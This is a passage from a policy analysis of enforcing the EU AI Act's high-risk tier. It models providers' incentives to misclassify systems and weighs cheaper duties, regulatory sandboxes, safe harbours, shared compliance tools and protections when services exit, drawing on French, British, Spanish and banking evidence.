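The authorities may not be able to spare even the smaller number of inspectors, who also have to investigate accidents, handle complaints and check whether high-risk systems meet their requirements. Member states told the Commission that they lacked money and people and had to compete with private employers for scarce skills. The Commission estimated that having national authorities supervise AI systems built on large general-purpose models would take 117 technical staff, assuming at least ten in each of ten countries and one in each of the other 17. It expected to need only 55 if it did the work in Brussels, and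 the 2026 amendment gave its AI Office wider powers over such systems.

Centralising that work frees some national staff, but national authorities remain responsible for the CV company and most other small providers. New York's experience suggests that an authority that mainly waits for complaints will find few misclassified hiring tools. The 2026 amendment may help a little, because equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can now get an AI provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must act without undue delay. A body investigating discrimination at an employer could discover that the software had been in the wrong tier from the start.

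Authorities in small countries could also share the audits, because a provider that has to correct its system must do so throughout the EU. Malta would not need to inspect a tool that Germany had already tested. To divide the work sensibly, the authorities need to know where each exempt system is on sale, and they will now have to ask the provider for that information.

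## Making the higher tier affordable and protecting access

More audits can stop a provider from misclassifying its system, but they cannot make an unprofitable system profitable. In the choice model, stricter policing drove the apprenticeship tool off the market because complying cost more than the tool earned. Legislators can prevent such exits by lowering the cost of complying with the higher tier, and they can protect the people who depend on a service when its provider leaves anyway.

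### The worked example with cheaper duties

Suppose K, the yearly cost of the higher tier's duties, falls from €50,000 to €20,000. The other figures stay the same, and the chance of being caught is 20%. Complying then costs €25,000 instead of €55,000.

| System | Comply, K = 50 | Comply, K = 20 | Reclassify | Best choice, K = 50 | Best choice, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV tool | 445 | 475 | 430 | Comply | Comply |
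| Exam tool | 5 | 35 | −10 | Comply | Comply |
| Apprenticeship tool | −25 | 5 | −40 | Withdraw | Comply |

All three systems stay on the market and comply. The apprenticeship tool's provider makes a profit as long as K is below 25.

Cheaper duties also make the authority's work easier. When K is 20, complying is cheaper than reclassifying once the chance of being caught passes 5%, instead of 15% when K is 50. The change matters most for very small companies. Even certain detection cannot deter a company with a turnover of €1 million when K is 50, but a 50% chance of its maximum fine of €30,000 is enough when K is 20. Enforcement is still necessary, because reclassifying remains cheaper if the authority checks almost nobody.

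### Smaller steps between tiers

A legislator can also shrink the jump in cost by adding a few basic duties to the lighter tier. If these cost each provider 10, reclassifying would save 10 less, and the chance of being caught would need to be only about 12% when K is 50.

Most systems in the lighter tier are harmless. By the Commission's assumptions, nearly 67,000 European companies develop AI that is not on the high-risk list. If basic duties cost each of them €10,000 a year, the total would be about €670 million a year, more than the Commission expected its whole package of AI amendments to save. Duties that apply to every system therefore have to cost almost nothing. One example is publishing a short description of what the system does.

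Heavier basic duties make more sense for listed systems that use the exemption filter, because at most 1,485 companies would have to meet them. A simple bias test would fit naturally into the assessment these companies already have to write. In 2026 the European Union made such tests easier by letting providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. But it specified that this change creates no duty to look for bias.

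Splitting one large cost increase into several smaller ones also helps. In the earlier example of a rule that costs €50,000 from the 50th employee, each extra employee added €8,000 to profit, so some firms gave up as many as six hires to stay at 49. Suppose the rule instead costs €10,000 at 50 employees and another €10,000 at each of 60, 70, 80 and 90. A firm loses €2,000 by hiring its 50th employee but more than recovers that with its 51st. No firm gives up more than one hire, although firms now have five thresholds to game instead of one.

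Adding intermediate tiers works less well when the boundaries depend on a system's purpose. A threshold of 60 employees needs no interpretation, but an extra tier between exempt and high-risk systems would need its own definition, guidelines and case law. Two or three well-defined tiers are probably better than six vague ones.

### Giving firms time to adjust

The AI Act exempts systems already on sale until they are significantly redesigned. A provider will therefore skip an improvement that would earn it €40,000 a year but trigger duties costing €50,000. A fixed end date for the exemption, like the 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities, would eventually remove this reason to avoid redesigns. Until then, the law could require providers to meet only the duties that concern the part they changed.

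France has tried delaying the effect of crossing a threshold. Under the 2019 PACTE law, in force since January 2020, many duties begin only when a firm has been at or above a size threshold for five consecutive calendar years. The law also grouped many of the thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) evaluated the reform for the French government in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*.

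French payroll records showed no marked cluster of firms just below 50 employees in either 2015 or 2022, but they showed about 4,400 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than expected from the general pattern of firm sizes. The threshold may discourage growth well before a firm reaches it, though something else could explain the excess. If all those firms had grown past 50 employees, France would have had about 13% more firms that large in 2022. The excess did not shrink after the reform.

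Firms' tax returns look more encouraging. In 2016, 39 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49, and by 2022 that had risen to 52. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the five-year delay may have made employers less afraid to declare their true size, but the ratio was already rising before the law took effect. They also suggest that it may have risen because the social security authorities have sent firms an official headcount since 2018.

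The evaluation came too early to show whether firms shrink in the fifth year to restart the count, which the law allows if they stay below the threshold for one full calendar year. Its data stop in 2022, but a firm that first crossed 50 in 2020 would not have completed five years until the end of 2024. French deputies had predicted such tactics when the bill was before parliament. *Amendement no 520*, by El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher, proposed shortening the delay to three years.

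A symmetrical rule would make this harder. Under the EU's general definition of a small or medium-sized company, for example, a company normally gains or loses that status only after two accounting years on the other side of the limit. Such a delay suits relief based on company size but not tiers based on purpose, since a tool that ranks applicants can treat them unfairly from its first day.

Postponing the whole law does even less to reduce costs. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, welcomed much of the 2026 amendment but pointed out that a later deadline does not change the cost of compliance. It also warned that there may be too few outside assessors by the new deadline.

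### Doing the same work once

A small company's heaviest costs are often for things that hundreds of others need too, such as a template for technical documentation or a set of CVs for testing hiring tools. If a good test set costs €60,000 to build, 30 providers could share one for €2,000 each instead of each building their own. The authority should keep some of the CVs secret, or providers will tune their tools to pass the test.

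The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to write a simplified documentation form for companies with up to 749 employees, which outside assessors must accept. The Commission must also publish a template for monitoring products after sale by September 2027. For AI in regulated products, it must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties may be limited because product safety law already gives equal protection, and it must request standards that cover both laws. The 2025 position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* also lists help that the Act already offers small firms, such as training, dedicated advice channels and support for joining the bodies that write standards.

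Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has published two introductory guides, thirteen on technical requirements, and a checklist. They are free and should save companies some legal fees, but a company with a guide to testing a CV tool still has to do the testing.

Simplified quality management is open only to small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises. This generally excludes a start-up if another company owns a quarter of it, although stakes held by venture capital funds and some other investors do not count. The rule prevents a large group from using a small subsidiary to get lighter duties, but it also excludes some genuinely small firms.

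Companies may also decline lighter duties. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (de Koker and Casanovas, 2024) describes a 2011 study of South African banks that kept full identity checks on a basic product for poor customers although the law allowed simpler ones. Compliance officers did not know how a court would read the exemption and expected stricter rules later. Changing forms and computer systems would also have been expensive, and the full checks gave the banks information for marketing. The study relied on interviews and workshops, so it shows why banks might refuse relief but does not measure how often they do.

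A start-up preparing its first compliance file has no old computer system to change, but it could share the banks' doubts about what the law allows. A supermarket chain might also refuse to buy a CV tool with only the simplified form, since the amendment obliges assessors, but not customers, to accept it. Singapore's financial regulator has tried to deal with excessive caution directly. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes circular on risk-proportionate source of wealth establishment* (2026) summarises the regulator's instruction to financial institutions to avoid disproportionate checks on where customers' wealth came from. An AI authority could likewise publish examples of sufficient documentation, and of work it does not expect.

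### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Joining is voluntary under the AI Act. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), small firms do not have to pay for the core services, and the final report can serve as evidence in later audits. But the report does not replace the conformity assessment.

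*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied Britain's sandbox for financial technology companies, the first of its kind. It matched 46 start-ups that entered the sandbox with 46 others founded in the same industry and year. The entrants averaged about 22 employees, compared with 11 for the others, and were more likely to raise money. But they did not become significantly larger or better at raising money after joining. The sandbox seems to have attracted or selected companies that were already stronger, more than it helped them improve.

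Hellmann and colleagues note that Cornelli and colleagues, using a different statistical model, found that entry raised average funding by about 15%. Hellmann and colleagues had so few companies in their own sample that they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Other companies may have gained more. When a start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more raised money after a year. Hellmann and his co-authors suggest that rivals could copy solutions the regulator had already accepted, such as an online quiz that investors used to certify their own knowledge. But they looked for a link in nine quarters, so some of the pattern may be chance. None of these results shows whether customers were safer.

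Spain ran the first AI sandbox in the EU from April 2025 to June 2026. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) reports that the programme received 44 applications and that 11 systems completed it. Companies received training, adapted their systems and then had them checked for compliance. This is the government's own account, and it does not report how much money the companies saved or how they would have managed without the sandbox.

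Sandboxes this small cannot lower costs for many providers directly. If all 27 member states matched Spain, 297 systems would complete a round. The Commission's assumptions imply that about 5,900 companies have a listed system that is not exempt, so one round would reach at most one in 20 of them. A sandbox is therefore most useful when the authority publishes what it learned, as AESIA did in its guides.

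*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament, cites a count by Ahern (2025) in which only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025 and 16 countries had announced no plans for one. ZEVEDI (2026) reports on a German pilot that used two cases to find out what companies want from a sandbox. The 2026 amendment moved the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027, four months before the main high-risk duties begin. If a company joins a sandbox on that date and the programme lasts as long as Spain's, it will finish almost a year after those duties begin.

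Marcelin also warns that providers might choose the least strict sandbox. The final report will be worth much less if authorities elsewhere know that one country passes everybody. Authorities could reduce this risk by using common test cases and sometimes exchanging inspectors.

### Failed attempts to share customer checks

Banks have had trouble sharing compliance work, even though they duplicate much of it. A company with accounts at four banks has to prove its identity and ownership to each of them. Singapore's banks and authorities planned a shared service that would check each customer once, but abandoned it. The head of the country's financial regulator says in The Edge Markets' *MAS aborts shared 'know your customer' project* that the service would have cost more than it saved the banks.

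ABS's *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project*, a review by the banks' own association, blames an ambitious design meant to bring different banks together and serve every type of client with one complete system. The association recommended starting smaller, dividing the market into segments or looking for better technology.

Dutch banks got further with Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, which looked for suspicious patterns across several banks' payments. In July 2024 they decided to wind it down. O'Donoghue (2024), in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, reported that the banks considered its model incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation. If legislators have not clearly permitted a shared service, it can fail after its members have paid to build it.

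Several banks may need the same facts about one customer, but an AI provider has little use for the documentation of a competitor's CV tool. Providers can still share tests, templates and information about components they have in common. If 200 hiring tools use the same language model, its developer can describe its known weaknesses once for all of them. Starting with one such component in one field would avoid Singapore's mistake, and test sets made from invented CVs would avoid many of the privacy problems of pooling customers' data.

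### Whether cheaper duties protect less

Critics of simplification can reasonably object that some duties are cheap because they achieve little. The next table shows two hypothetical ways to cut K from 50 to 20.

| Yearly cost, in thousands of euros | Original duties | Shared tools | Weaker duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management and paperwork | 28 | 9 | 20 |
| Testing for bias and errors | 14 | 7 | 0 |
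| Monitoring after sale | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The provider pays 20 with either shared tools or weaker duties, so it makes the same choice in both cases. Shared tools protect applicants better because they keep the testing and monitoring in place, whereas the weaker duties require only paperwork.

A weaker duty can protect more people than a strict one if many more firms comply with it. Suppose strict duties prevent 80% of the harm from a system whose provider complies, and lighter duties prevent 60%. Strict duties then prevent 40% of all harm if half of providers comply, while lighter duties prevent 54% if 90% comply. Strict duties would prevent more than that if over 67.5% of providers complied with them. Weakening the duties mainly reduces protection where most firms already comply.

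The European Union says its relief for small firms keeps the same level of protection. Nobody can check this before the duties apply, but an authority could later run a secret set of CVs through CV-screening tools from companies just below and just above the size limit. If the tools made under the simplified rules performed worse, it would be evidence that the relief had gone too far.

A company's size is a poor guide to how much harm its system can do. A firm with eight employees can sell a CV-screening tool to a supermarket chain that receives 6,000 applications a year. Such a firm could reasonably be allowed to write shorter documents, but not to do less testing. The amount of testing should depend on how many people the system affects and how badly it could harm them.

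### Safe harbours for honest mistakes

A safe harbour protects a firm from a penalty if the firm meets stated conditions. The AI Act contains limited versions, such as the presumption of compliance for providers that follow a recognised standard. A company in a sandbox cannot be fined under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for damage to others.

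Colorado's 2024 law had a broader defence for companies that found and corrected their own violations and followed a recognised system for managing AI risk. The law never took effect, so it provides no evidence of how companies would have used the defence.

In the choice model, a safe harbour for providers in the higher tier lowers l, their remaining exposure to fines. Cutting l from 5 to 0 lowers the cost of complying from 55 to 50. Extending the safe harbour to providers that wrongly chose the lighter tier would be a mistake, because it would reduce S to zero. Reclassifying would then cost only 10, and all three providers would do it. A provider should therefore have to accept the higher tier before it can use the safe harbour.

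The provider should also have to show test results and corrections, not just extensive documentation. The protection should cover only fines, so the provider would still have to fix the system and compensate anyone it harmed.

A safe harbour would change a bank's decision more than a small AI provider's, because the small provider's maximum fine is modest. For that provider, lowering K matters much more.

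### Notice, reasons and a right to a service

Cheaper duties will not keep every service on the market. EU law gives people some protection against losing a bank account. A 2014 directive gives anyone legally resident in the EU a right to a basic payment account, unless opening it would breach money-laundering rules. According to the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, a bank there may close an account for particular reasons, such as unauthorised use, sometimes immediately and sometimes with at least two months' notice. The bank should explain its decision where possible and tell the customer about legal review.

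The directive protects only consumers, so it would not have helped Dahabshiil. France also lets its central bank designate a bank for a business that has been unable to open an account, but a basic account does not give a money-transfer firm the foreign payment links it needs.

| Protection | Does it suit AI services? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before closure | Yes, with time to export data | A dangerous system may have to stop at once |
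| Reasons for a refusal or closure | Yes, for customers and regulators | The company may give a convenient reason |
| Right to a basic service | Only where the service itself is essential | There is no standard AI product to guarantee |
| Public provision | For small groups with a serious need | The public system must meet the same duties |

Notice is the easiest to transfer. Woebot's users had about two months before the app closed. A patient who has recorded months of symptoms also needs a copy of the data and help finding another service. A hospital may need longer because it has to test a replacement and retrain its staff.

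Requiring reasons would cost little and help regulators distinguish weak sales from expensive duties. They could use a short form to ask whether the company had tested the system, what compliance would have cost, and how many users it had. The authority should be able to check these answers against the company's accounts.

A general right to an AI service makes much less sense than a right to a bank account. Bank accounts are fairly similar, and it is hard to receive wages or pay rent without one. A job applicant needs a fair assessment, whether or not it involves a CV-ranking tool. If a tool cannot process her foreign degree, she needs a right to have a person consider her application. Likewise, someone a bank's credit system cannot assess needs another way to apply for the loan.

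Some specialised services are closer to essential. A blind person may depend on an app that reads letters aloud, and a patient with a rare disease may have only one suitable diagnostic tool. A government could buy such a service for everyone who needs it, run one itself, or pay part of the provider's compliance costs. The apprenticeship tool would lose €25,000 a year at the original compliance cost. If 2,000 applicants used it, a subsidy of just over €12.50 each would keep it available. The government would still have to decide whether the tool was worth that much, and whether a good careers adviser would be better.

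Suppliers of general models may pose a problem more like that of correspondent banks. A start-up that builds diagnostic or hiring software can lose its product if its model supplier forbids high-risk uses. Forcing suppliers to accept every customer would be excessive, because some uses are unsafe. Legislators could instead require the largest suppliers to give notice, explain refusals and consider evidence about the particular customer. Regulators have long asked banks to do something similar, often without success, so the requirement would need penalties for noncompliance.

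### What regulators should record before December 2027

Authorities need to start collecting figures now, because they cannot reconstruct most of them later. They should continue for at least two years after the main high-risk duties begin.

| What to record | How to record it | Problem to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Exits, delays and regional blocks, with reasons | Check a fixed list of products every quarter and send a short form to companies that leave | Voluntary surveys miss firms that have closed |
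| Exemption claims by sector and condition | Use the EU register, and before the filter applies, test a sample of products | Companies may call a system exempt without changing it |
| Firms near thresholds | Use payroll records, audited accounts and developers' training records | Companies may report a false figure |
| Service to small or vulnerable users | Record prices, minimum contracts, languages and accessibility, and send test enquiries | A product can stay on sale but refuse the people who need it |

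The source of the data matters. In French tax returns for 2018, Mikayelyan and colleagues counted 1,213 firms that declared 49 employees and only 537 that declared 50. Without payroll records to check against, a regulator would have thought that hundreds of firms had stopped hiring.

### A before-and-after study

Researchers could compare new hiring tools that rank applicants, which are on the high-risk list, with new sales-forecasting tools, which are not. Both groups should come from companies of similar size. Suppose researchers count EU launches for a year before and a year after the duties begin, and get these invented results.

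| New products in the EU | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools that rank applicants | 80 | 56 | −30% |
| Hiring databases without ranking | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Sales-forecasting tools | 80 | 72 | −10% |

If ranking tools had followed the same trend as forecasting tools, 72 would have launched. The estimated loss due to the duties would therefore be 16. Database launches would have fallen to 18 on the same trend, but they rose to 30, which is 12 above the trend. So perhaps 12 of the 16 missing ranking tools became databases and four never launched. Researchers should test a sample of the databases to see whether any of them rank people.

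At first, launches are a better measure than closures because the Act exempts products already on sale. But a rush to launch in autumn 2027, just before the deadline, would make the year before the deadline look unusually busy and exaggerate the fall afterwards. Researchers should therefore start counting in December 2026 and report the last six months before the deadline separately.

Improvements in AI could also mislead the researchers. If recruiters switch to general chatbots, companies will launch fewer ranking tools even without the Act. Comparing launches of the same products in Britain, where the Act does not apply, would help separate the two causes, as long as the researchers leave out British companies that also sell in the EU.
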